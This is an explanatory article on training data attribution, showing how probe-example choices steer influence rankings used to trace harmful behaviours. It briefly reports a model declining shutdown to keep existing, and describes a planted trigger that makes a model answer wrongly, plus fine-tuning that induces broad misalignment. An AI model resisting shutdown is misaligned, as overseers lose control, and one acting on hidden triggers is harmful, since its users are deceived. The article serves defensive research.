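# How the Choice of Probe Examples Defines What a Behaviour Attribution Traces

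## What is a behaviour attribution, and what are its probe examples?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces what a model does back to its training data. A behaviour attribution is a ranking of training documents by their estimated contribution to some behaviour of the model, such as writing toxic text, flattering users or deceiving them. Developers use these rankings to decide which documents to remove or rewrite. The calculation represents the behaviour only through a set of sample prompts, usually with answers, called probe examples.

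Suppose a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved chat model (trains it further on a small specialised dataset) on wrong career advice. The model learns to give wrong career advice, but it also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to careers. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) documents it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance; good advice in the same fields had no such effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45% of the resulting model's answers to their test questions were misaligned, compared with very few of the original model's. All 5,900 documents are bad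 advice, so separating good from bad doesn't help the developer, who needs to know which documents did most to make the model harmful in general.

### Parameters, loss and the missing document

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A word to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss on the usual logarithmic scale, and a word to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Training changes the parameters in many small steps against the gradient to reduce the loss on the training documents.

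The developer's question is then how the model would behave if document z had been missing from its training. One could delete z, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of 5,900 documents would take 5,900 training runs, and the datasets on which companies first train their models are far larger. Most deletions would also change very little, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, so even a perfect answer would mostly rank tiny effects. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, judged retraining for every document prohibitively slow. They instead used a technique from robust statistics that estimates the effect from the finished model alone.

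### The influence function

The technique starts by giving z slightly more weight in training instead of deleting it. Call the extra weight ε. In the finished model the parameters sit at a low point of the average training loss, where its gradient is zero. The extra weight adds a pull of ε times the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the training loss balances that pull. Multiplying this shift by the rate at which the behaviour changes with the parameters, and dividing by ε, gives the influence function:

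influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- θ is the full list of the trained model's parameters.
- z is one training document, and ℓ(z) is the model's loss on it.
- φ (phi) is the behaviour, expressed as a single number that depends on the parameters. This number is the readout.
- ∇ marks a gradient: ∇ℓ(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter, and ∇φ(θ) does the same for the readout.
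- H, the Hessian, is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. It records how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised T lays the first list on its side, so that the whole product comes out as one number.

An invented model with two parameters shows what H does. In this model, φ rises equally fast with either parameter, so ∇φ is (1, 1). Training on document A increases only the first parameter (its loss gradient is (−1, 0)), and training on document B increases only the second (its loss gradient is (0, −1)). Without H, each document would have an influence of 1. If the training loss curves four times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second, the influence of A drops to 0.25 and that of B stays at 1, because the rest of the training data hold the first parameter more firmly in place. Koh and Liang describe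 this as the resistance of the other training points.

Setting ε to −1/n, where n is the number of training documents, estimates the effect of deleting one document. In a set of 5,900, removing B would lower φ by about 1/5,900.

The meaning of an influence score's sign depends on what φ measures. If φ measures the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, the documents suspected of causing that answer are those with large positive influence. If φ is the loss on the same answer, they are those with large negative influence, since they make the answer easier to predict. Some works reverse the sign in the definition. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the document would reduce the model's confidence in its answer.

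The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) concede that the formula matches retraining poorly for such networks. They interpret it as estimating how the model would change if it had to fit z slightly better while its parameters and its other predictions stayed close to their current values.

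### Cheaper relatives

For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Most practical methods approximate it or do without it.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the table. It treats each layer separately, builds that layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables, then corrects the scale of the result. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

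Gradient similarity drops H and compares ∇φ with ∇ℓ(z). A document scores high if a training step on it would move the parameters in the direction that favours the behaviour. Many researchers use the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which ignores their lengths, so documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up such comparisons over the course of training. It multiplies the two gradients at several saved stages of the run, weights each product by the size of the training steps at that stage, and sums the results. This estimates how much of the fall in loss during training came from steps on z, which differs from the effect of leaving z out. If the dataset contains several near-copies of a document, deleting one changes almost nothing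 because the model still learns from the others, so a leave-one-out estimate gives each copy almost no influence. TracIn does assign influence to each copy, because training on every one of them helped to lower the loss.

Representation similarity uses no gradients. It compares the internal numbers the model computes while reading z with those it computes while reading a probe example, typically at the last word and in the last layer. It is fast, but it doesn't estimate how training on z changes the model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, classes it as a baseline rather than an attribution method.

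A developer cannot expect two of these methods to produce the same list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models and five tasks, and found low agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients, internal states and shared words. They suggest that such methods can still perform about equally well in practical tests because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even where their full rankings differ.

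The methods differ just as widely in accuracy. In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked several methods against 400 retrained copies. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, a compute-intensive method that computes the gradient back through every step of the training run. A developer who controls the training and can pay for the computation can therefore make the estimation error very small. The result still depends on the choice of φ, because even an exact method gives the influence on the readout that the developer wrote down.

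### Where the probe examples come in

In the early work, φ usually stood for one piece of data. Koh and Liang used the loss on a single test image, and Grosse and colleagues typically used one prompt with one answer. In their best-known case, the prompt asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked texts included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal regrets that its crew must leave, and a story about a man near death in the desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked texts were unrelated passages containing words like "continue" and "existing". Each list explains that one answer and was not meant to settle where a general reluctance to be shut down comes from.

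Such a reluctance is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, and no single answer shows it in full. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object to attribution from single examples for this reason, since there are endless ways to write a sycophantic reply. They therefore define φ broadly, as any smooth function of the parameters, such as the summed loss over a whole test set.

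The usual remedy is therefore a probe set, meaning all the probe examples that together stand for one behaviour. The attribution literature calls its members queries or reference examples. With m of them, φ is typically the average

φ(θ) = (φ₁(θ) + … + φₘ(θ)) / m

where φ₁ is the readout for the first probe example, and so on. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the influence of z on the behaviour is the mean of its influences on the m examples, and the ranking follows whatever they have in common. These sets can be small. Jiao and colleagues used between 10 and 30 reference examples to represent unsafe behaviour, and searched with them through a little over 10,000 training documents.

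Jiao and colleagues took answers from existing datasets, because answers generated by the model made detection worse. Work of 2026 on emergent misalignment goes the other way and uses the model's own answers, graded by a second model. Paulo and colleagues put 44 questions to the fine-tuned model and collected ten answers to each. The judge, a model called Qwen 3 32B, scored every answer from 0 to 9, with anything below 3 counting as misaligned. A score of this kind has no gradient, since the judge stands outside the model under study. The way round this is to use the scores as weights on something that does have one, the probability of each answer. In simplified form, the readout is

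φ(θ) = average of (s − s̄) · log p(answer | question)

where s is the score of an answer, s̄ is the mean score of the ten answers to the same question, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Suppose, for brevity, that a question has four answers with scores 9, 7, 2 and 2. The mean is 5, so the weights are 4, 2, −3 and −3. This φ rises when the model comes to favour its better answers over its harmful ones, and the documents that push it down are the ones the developer is looking for. Subtracting the mean also makes features that all the answers share, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancel out. It has a side effect too: a question whose ten answers all receive the same score, however harmful they are, has weights of zero and drops out of the attribution.

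A probe example is a piece of text that a person can read, but many researchers also use "probe" to mean a linear classifier on activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The classifier uses a weighted sum of those numbers to separate texts with some trait from texts without it, and its weights define a direction inside the model. The "probe" in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 article from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a closely related vector. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts to which a model had begun to give harmful answers after further training, computed the difference in activations between each new answer and the earlier refusal, and averaged the differences to get this vector.

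### Terms from psychometrics

Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, has terms for judging an unobserved quality from a handful of answers. In an arithmetic test of twenty word problems, the ability to do arithmetic is the construct, the unobserved quality that the test is meant to measure, and each problem is an item. The test has high reliability if a pupil would get much the same mark on another twenty problems of the same kind. Its validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the mark as a measure of arithmetic ability. If the problems are wordy, a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly will do badly on both sets, so the test is reliable but is not a valid measure of that pupil's arithmetic ability.

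By analogy, the disposition that a developer wants to trace is the construct and the probe examples are the items. Naming the construct is hard because "misaligned" covers many kinds of conduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects that a single misalignment rate shows how often a model misbehaves but not in which ways, and its benchmark measures eight misaligned behaviours separately. The 44 questions of Paulo and colleagues are also mixed, and the researchers sort them into everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. The fine-tuned models misbehave most on the last group, where the questions are more likely to ask for advice, as the training documents do. A developer who averages over all 44 is deciding, perhaps without stating it, what "harmful" means.

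## Why do the probe examples decide what is being traced?

In the influence formula, only the gradient ∇φ(θ) represents the behaviour. The other two parts, H⁻¹ and ∇ℓ(z), depend only on the model and its training data. What a developer means by "toxic" or "deceptive" therefore affects the ranking only through ∇φ(θ). Two probe sets with the same combined gradient produce the same ranking, even if the developer labels one "deception" and the other "rudeness".

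### How probe examples combine

The influence scores of a probe set average in the same way as its readouts, and this also holds with unequal weights. If a developer gives each of the m probe examples a weight w, so that

φ(θ) = w₁φ₁(θ) + … + wₘφₘ(θ)

then

influence of z on φ = w₁ × (influence of z on φ₁) + … + wₘ × (influence of z on φₘ)

Using a plain sum instead of an average multiplies every score by m and leaves the ranking as it was.

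This rule doesn't depend on the approximations in the influence function. If the developer deleted z and retrained the model, the change in the average readout would still be the average of the changes in the separate readouts. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the same property to save computation in MAGIC, which normally needs a separate pass back through the training run for each probe example. A single pass with a weighted sum of the probe examples' gradients gives the sum of their influence scores with the same weights.

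*Gradient Preprocessing*, a documentation page for the attribution library Bergson, describes a command that combines all the probe gradients into one mean or sum without storing the individual ones. Someone who sees only the resulting scores can't tell whether they reflect the whole probe set or a few of its members.

To see what survives the averaging, split each probe gradient into a part c that all the examples share and a part e that belongs to one example. The average is then

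c + (e₁ + … + eₘ) / m

If the individual parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the length of their average over m probe examples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. If the shared part c has length 1 and each individual part has length 3, then with one probe example the individual part is three times as long as c. With nine examples, the average of the individual parts is about as long as c, and with 36 it is about half as long.

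The shared part doesn't shrink, whatever it consists of. If every probe answer is both hostile and a numbered list, both features remain in c, and adding a thousand more hostile numbered lists won't separate them. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) model gradients as a shared signal plus independent noise, and find that the shared signal reflects the format of the answers more than the task.

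### Hostility and profanity

An invented model with only two directions of change shows how this can mislead. Axis 1 is hostility and axis 2 is profanity. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out H and describe each training document by how a training step on it moves the model. A polite but hostile document is (3, 0), and a friendly but profane one is (0, 2).

The developer wants to trace hostility and chooses a probe example in which the model insults someone with a lot of swearing. Its gradient is (1, 2), with hostility first and profanity second. A document's score is its hostility number times the probe's, plus its profanity number times the probe's. The hostile document scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3, and the friendly one scores 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The friendly document ranks first, although the calculation contains no error. Cosine similarity widens the gap, with 0.45 for the hostile document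 and 0.89 for the friendly one.

Now the developer adds a matched contrast, a friendly text with just as much swearing, whose gradient is (0, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0), and the scores become 3 and 0. The result depends on how good the match is:

| Contrast subtracted | Remaining probe gradient | Hostile document (3, 0) | Profane document (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 3 | 4 |
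| (0, 1), too little swearing | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 2), equal swearing | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3), too much swearing | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |

When the contrast contains too much swearing, the friendly document appears to make the model less hostile. The mistake is easy to see in this toy model, but a real gradient has billions of entries, and none of them represents profanity alone, so a developer can't tell from the gradient which feature produced a score.

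### Probe examples with large gradients

Even when probe examples are weighted equally, one with a large gradient can dominate the average. Suppose nine probe examples have the gradient (1, 0), which is pure hostility, and a tenth has (0, 20). Their average is (0.9, 2). The hostile document now scores 2.7 and the profane one 4, so the tenth example alone has put the profane document first.

Scaling each probe gradient to length 1 before averaging gives an average of (0.9, 0.1) and scores of 2.7 and 0.2. Scaling only the average to length 1 doesn't change the documents' relative scores, because it divides every score by the same number. Either procedure can appear in a paper as "we normalised the gradients". Bergson's documentation warns that a related operation, which rescales each parameter separately, gives a different result when applied to the mean gradient than when applied to each gradient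 before averaging.

Real probe gradients differ by far more than a factor of 20. Chen and colleagues computed exact influence scores for 1,000 test images on an image classifier and for 600 pieces of text on a small language model. For each image or text, they measured the overall size of its influence scores across all training examples. The largest was several hundred million times the smallest for the images, and tens of millions of times the smallest for the texts. The top quarter of the images accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size, and the top quarter of the texts for 77.1%. Ranking the examples by the size of their own gradients gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.999 for the images and 0.996 for the texts. A developer can therefore check for dominant probe examples by comparing gradient sizes before computing any influence scores.

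Such differences arise partly from the model's confidence. When the readout is the loss, its gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain of the answer, so probe examples that the model finds easy contribute little. The length of the answer also matters. The loss on an answer is usually the average over its words, and the gradients of many words partly cancel in that average, so a single "Yes" may carry unusual weight in a probe set of long paragraphs. *LESS* (2024), which introduced a widely used method of selecting fine-tuning data, found that gradients become smaller as answers grow longer, and switched to cosine similarity for that reason.

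The imbalance can affect whole groups of probe examples. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied that method to Llama-3-8B with the same number of validation examples from each of seven benchmarks. General-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU had much larger average influence scores than logic problems, although the MMLU questions resembled the training data less. The selection therefore favoured data for MMLU, but this did not improve performance on MMLU. With a tenth of the data, the resulting model scored 64.7, against 64.9 for a random selection. To correct the imbalance, they first standardise the scores for each validation example by subtracting the mean over all training documents and dividing by the standard deviation.

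Some methods avoid averaging. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) goes through the target examples one at a time and picks a top-scoring training document for each. This ensures that a document is picked for a rare kind of probe example, but one is also picked for a badly chosen example.

### Four choices inside a probe set

The phrase "a probe set for toxicity" covers at least four decisions:

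- The prompts fix the situations in which the developer looks for the behaviour.
- The answers may come from people, from an existing dataset, from another model or from the model under study. They fix which words the readout rewards.
- The readout turns an answer into a number, such as its loss, the logit of one word or a margin between two answers. A logit is the raw number that a model computes for each possible next word before it converts those numbers into probabilities.
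- The weights say how much each answer counts. Paulo and colleagues derive them from the judge's scores.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the derivation permits any readout, but that some work better in practice. It uses the absolute error for regression, the log-odds of the correct class for most classifiers, and the training loss for GPT-2.

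A study of grammar shows all four decisions written out. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia and traced 15 grammatical phenomena. Each probe example is a pair of sentences from an existing test collection that differ only in grammaticality, such as one in which several adults "noticed themselves" and one in which they "noticed herself". The margin m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The obvious readout would be accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. It has no usable gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters either leaves accuracy where it is or makes it jump. They use a smooth substitute instead:

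φ = average of −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of this readout contains the factor σ(−m), which acts as a weight. The factor is 0.5 for a pair on which the model is undecided (m = 0) and 0.018 for a pair the model gets right easily (m = 4), so the undecided pair counts about 28 times as much as the easy one. Averaging first within each type of sentence pair and then over the types keeps a type with more pairs from counting for more.

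They then took the 60,000 most influential sentences for each phenomenon, excluding those that contained the construction itself, and retrained without them. Accuracy on new pairs fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points for the same phenomenon, compared with 0.3 points for the others. Only the probe set and the filter for direct examples changed between phenomena, while the corpus and attribution method stayed the same. Each probe set led to data that mattered mainly for the part of grammar it tested.

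### Different questions and poor estimates

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attribution methods can rank the same documents differently and both be correct, because they may be measuring different quantities. In the paper's account, an influence score has a definite meaning only after someone specifies three things: the behaviour, which is a number that measures what the model does; the intervention on the training example, such as deleting it; and the training process by which the model responds. Influence is the value of the behaviour after the intervention minus its value before, averaged over any randomness in training.

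The familiar methods differ in this specification, even when they all use the same probe set:

| Method | Intervention on the document | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Extra weight | One training step |
| TracIn | Extra weight | Effects of steps added up over training |
| Influence function | Very slight extra weight | Moves to a new minimum nearby |
| Leave-one-out | Removal | Complete retraining |

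Li and colleagues use the term "specification mismatch" for disagreement that comes from different specifications. Approximation error is the gap between an estimate and the exact answer under one fixed specification. The low agreement that Schoenegger and Roth found between families of methods could come from both, so it doesn't by itself show that any method is inaccurate.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly recommends separating the target from the approximation used to estimate it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also separates errors in the algorithm from errors caused by assuming a different training procedure from the real one, such as a different optimiser. It counts both as errors, whereas Li and colleagues would call the wrong optimiser a mismatch. Calling it an error seems right for a developer who wants to know about one particular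 training run.

To demonstrate a mismatch without approximation error, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The model's training loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the true effect of each intervention exactly. They ranked 1,000 training pictures for each of 1,000 queries, changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

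Changing the readout from the loss to the logit of the correct class gave a τ of 0.408 between the two exact rankings, so they agreed on about 70% of pairs. They differ because the loss also depends on the logits of the wrong classes. If the correct class is "shirt", a training picture may raise the "shirt" logit but raise the "coat" logit even more, which increases the logit readout and makes the prediction worse. Using the hard margin, the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, raised the τ with the loss to 0.747.

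The rankings also depended on choices other than the readout. The ranking from deleting a picture and the ranking from giving it extra weight had a τ between 0.980 and 0.771, depending on the amount of weight. The largest disagreement came from the training process, where the ranking for a single training step and the ranking from the influence function had a τ of only 0.043. Even with a perfect probe set, the developer therefore still has to choose a method, and that choice can change the whole ranking.

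Using the log-odds of the correct class as the readout gave exactly the same ranking as using the loss, since one always rises when the other falls. This is guaranteed for a single query but not for a probe set. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the gradient of the log-odds is 1/(1 − p) times as long as the gradient of the loss. Switching from loss to log-odds therefore multiplies the length of a probe example's gradient by 2 if p is 50% and by 100 if p is 99%, which changes how much each example counts in an average over the probe set.

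Once the specification is fixed, the remaining disagreement is approximation error. The usual linear estimate of a training step's effect became less accurate for the loss and the hard margin as Li and colleagues made the step larger. It stayed accurate for the logit because the logit in this model is linear in the parameters. The readout can therefore affect both what a method estimates and how accurately it does so.

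### Finding mislabelled images

For larger models nobody can compute the exact answers, so Li and colleagues planted faults in the training data and checked which readouts detected them. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a fifth of them with wrong labels. They used another 5,000 pictures with verified labels as the probe set. A good attribution should rank the mislabelled pictures as the most harmful to the predictions on the verified ones.

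They scored each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of examples so far that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty examples found so far. The area is roughly the average precision at the ranks where faulty examples appear. If two of five documents are faulty and ranked first and fourth, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of faulty examples, which is 0.2 in their data.

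| Method | Loss | Logit of the correct class | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn does much better with the logit than with the loss. LiSSA, a way of approximating H⁻¹ that Koh and Liang used, does better with the loss than with the logit, and best with the hard margin. These differences between logit and loss held at all five rates of wrong labels that Li and colleagues tried, from 5% to 40%, and in four kinds of network. If they had tested only with the loss, LiSSA would have looked far better than TracIn, and if they had tested only with the logit, it would have looked worse. The readout alone can't explain the results, since both methods used the same three readouts. Approximation error, which can differ between readouts, may be part of the explanation.

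The differences also appeared after retraining. Retraining without the 10% of pictures that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

A language model's reply has several parts, and each readout responds to some of them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions from ScienceQA. Each training reply contained an explanation followed by an answer letter. They gave 500 replies a wrong letter but kept the explanation, and gave another 500 an explanation from a different question but kept the right letter. The probe set was 500 clean questions. A random ranking would score about 0.1 on either fault.

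For the wrong letters, readouts based on the answer (its logit or its margin over the strongest competitor) reached an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 across four attribution methods, while the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. For the wrong explanations, the explanation loss did better, scoring 0.596 with gradient similarity compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. Both tests used the same model, questions and training data. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same reversal.

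The loss on the whole reply, a common default, was also better at finding wrong explanations than wrong letters. This loss is averaged over all the words, so the letter contributes one fortieth of it in a 40-word reply. A developer who uses it to trace wrong answers is therefore mostly tracing explanations.

Representation similarity uses no readout, and on the wrong letters it scored 0.100, no better than chance. Li and colleagues then multiplied the similarity by two quantities: how the readout changes with the model's output on the probe example, and how the training loss changes with its output on the document. The score rose to 0.984 with both quantities but was 0.052 with either one alone. The representations evidently held enough information to find the wrong letters, but the method also needed information about which part of the output was at issue.

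### A behaviour that depends on a condition

Harmful behaviour often appears only in certain circumstances. To imitate this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer wrongly when a question had both a "Review Set" heading and a note about a "calibration protocol". Of 5,000 training examples, 500 taught this behaviour. Another 500 paired the same note with a "Practice Set" heading and a correct answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the questions that met both conditions, and answered about 94% of the control questions correctly.

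TracIn found the 500 harmful examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the readout was the logit of the wrong answer. Its score was only 0.481 when the readout was the loss on the whole reply, and that score varied widely between training runs. Representation similarity scored 0.492, but 21% of its top 500 examples were harmless ones with the note, twice the share in a random selection. Its ranking seems to reflect the wording of the note as well as the behaviour.

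The other three gradient methods still scored poorly with either answer readout, reaching at most 0.221. TracIn again scored higher with the logit than with the whole-reply loss in Gemma (0.855 against 0.246) and in Llama (0.464 against 0.115). However, Llama learned the planted behaviour less well, and representation similarity did better there, at 0.626.

Li and colleagues also kept TracIn and the logit and changed the probe examples themselves. The prompt either met both conditions or was clean, and the target was either the planted wrong answer or the correct one:

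| Prompt | Wrong answer as target | Correct answer as target |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Clean | 0.308 | 0.165 |

Changing only the target answer lowered the method's score from near the top of the scale to below chance. This drop is expected from the sign of the attribution scores. The harmful examples work against the correct answer, so they fall near the bottom when the data is ranked by how much it supports that answer.

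In all these tests the experimenters knew which examples were faulty and could see which readout found them. A developer tracing a behaviour that arose on its own doesn't know which examples are faulty, but can still check a readout by removing the examples it ranks highest and retraining the model. When Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest with the logit as the readout, the planted behaviour fell from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 harmful examples lowered it to 5.0%. With the explanation loss as the readout, removing the top 500 left it at 79.5%.

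## What happens when probe examples share surface features with harmless data?

Toxic messages are often short and informal, and many deal with the same few topics. If most of the probe examples for toxicity share these features, averaging the examples' gradients preserves the features. A harmless message in the same tone then gets a high influence score, like the friendly but profane document in the two-axis example. Such features are surface confounds, meaning that they accompany the behaviour in the probe set without being part of it.

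The effect of a confound depends on how many harmless documents share it. Suppose a dataset contains 100 toxic documents, all with the same tone, and 10,000 harmless ones, and a method ranks them by that tone alone. If no harmless document has the tone, the 100 toxic documents come first and the ranking looks perfect. If 1% of the harmless documents have it, half of the top 200 are harmless. A benchmark without harmless look-alikes can therefore make a confounded attribution look good.

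### Refusals among the harmless data

Jiao and colleagues tested both situations in DATE-LM. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary conversations plus fewer than 100 unsafe examples, each a harmful request with an answer that complies. The unsafe examples came from one of three collections: ToxicChat (97 examples), XSTest-response (66) or JailbreakBench (70). The probe examples were other unsafe examples from the same collection. In a second version, the training data also contained between 66 and 121 refusals, each a harmful request with an answer that declines it. Developers add such refusals to make models safer, so real training data may well contain them.

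The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three collections. A random ranking would score below 0.01. The first four rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last two are for classifiers that read the documents directly.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.371 | 0.234 |
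| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |

All four similarity methods lost accuracy, while the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues found many refusals among the 100 documents that the attribution methods ranked highest, and concluded that these methods are very sensitive to similarities in style.

A method that recognises perfectly which documents come from ToxicChat but can't tell a harmful answer from a refusal would rank the 97 unsafe examples and the 66 refusals at the top in random order, for an AUPRC of about 97/163, or 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.35 for XSTest-response and 0.41 for JailbreakBench. Representation similarity scored 0.60 on ToxicChat, 0.64 on XSTest-response and 0.51 on JailbreakBench. Its near-perfect score on ToxicChat without refusals therefore seems to have come almost entirely from recognising the dataset. On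 XSTest-response, it did pick up some of the difference between complying and refusing.

Gradient methods show the same pattern on a smaller model, Pythia-1B. Without refusals, cosine similarity ranked all 70 unsafe JailbreakBench examples ahead of all 10,000 conversations, for a perfect score of 1.000. Adding 100 refusals lowered its score to 0.434, close to the imaginary method's 0.41. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the highly structured texts in JailbreakBench made the original task easy.

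The averages combine very different results, though. For LESS on Llama-3.1-8B, adding refusals lowered the AUPRC on JailbreakBench from 0.767 to 0.114 but raised it on XSTest-response from 0.615 to 0.744. The model was also trained on the refusals, so they may have changed the model as well as adding competing examples to the ranking.

Answers also bring harmless features into the probe examples. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, point out that most of the words in a long harmful answer are harmless. The few harmful words have stronger gradients, but the many ordinary words outweigh them when a method adds up the gradients. This is one reason Jiao and colleagues avoided answers generated by the model. When harmful answers from Pythia-1B replaced JailbreakBench's own, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is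 worse than chance.

### Why a classifier escapes the confound

WildGuard is a language model trained to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. It has therefore learned the distinction that the second version of DATE-LM tests. The attribution methods had only 10 to 30 harmful examples, and nothing to indicate which of the examples' shared features mattered.

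For the same reason, a collection's recognisable tone does not help WildGuard. On ToxicChat without refusals it scored 0.560, far below representation similarity's 0.989. Someone who saw only that comparison would choose representation similarity, which is the wrong tool for finding harmful text.

Finding harmful text is a different task from finding the text that made a model harmful. Pan and colleagues object to classifiers because a classifier gives a document the same score whichever model trains on it. A classifier can also miss the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and toxicity filters let such examples through.

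DATE-LM's AUPRC counts any unsafe document as a correct find, and the classifiers were built to detect unsafe documents. To compare effects on the model, Jiao and colleagues took the data without refusals, removed the 30 highest-ranked documents for each method, and retrained. The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that a judge model rated as fully harmful.

| Documents removed | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
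|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30 by representation similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |

LESS did best on all three, although it was the worst of the three methods at detecting unsafe documents. This is only weak evidence for using attribution, because 32.0% of the answers from a model trained on no unsafe ToxicChat examples were still fully harmful, a higher share than after any of the three removals. Either the measurement is noisy or the removed documents included harmless ones that had also weakened the model's refusals.

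### Shared words in fact tracing

Shared vocabulary is the usual confound in fact tracing, the search for the training documents behind a factual answer. A question about a sitcom and a document about the same sitcom both contain its name, the network and the dates, so a keyword search can match them without access to the model. On FTRACE, an older benchmark, the keyword method BM25 placed 87% of the supporting documents in its top 50. With Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity of gradients placed 26% in the top 50, and LESS placed 4%.

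Jiao and colleagues broke this overlap by planting false facts. They picked 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced the first entity with the second in half of the training examples that had the first as their answer. One altered example gives Canada as the country where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. After training, the model also answers "Canada" when it completes a sentence about where the Italian Pietro Ferrero died. The two sentences have little in common except the false answer. BM25 now found only 31% of the altered examples, while gradient similarity and representation similarity each found 63%.

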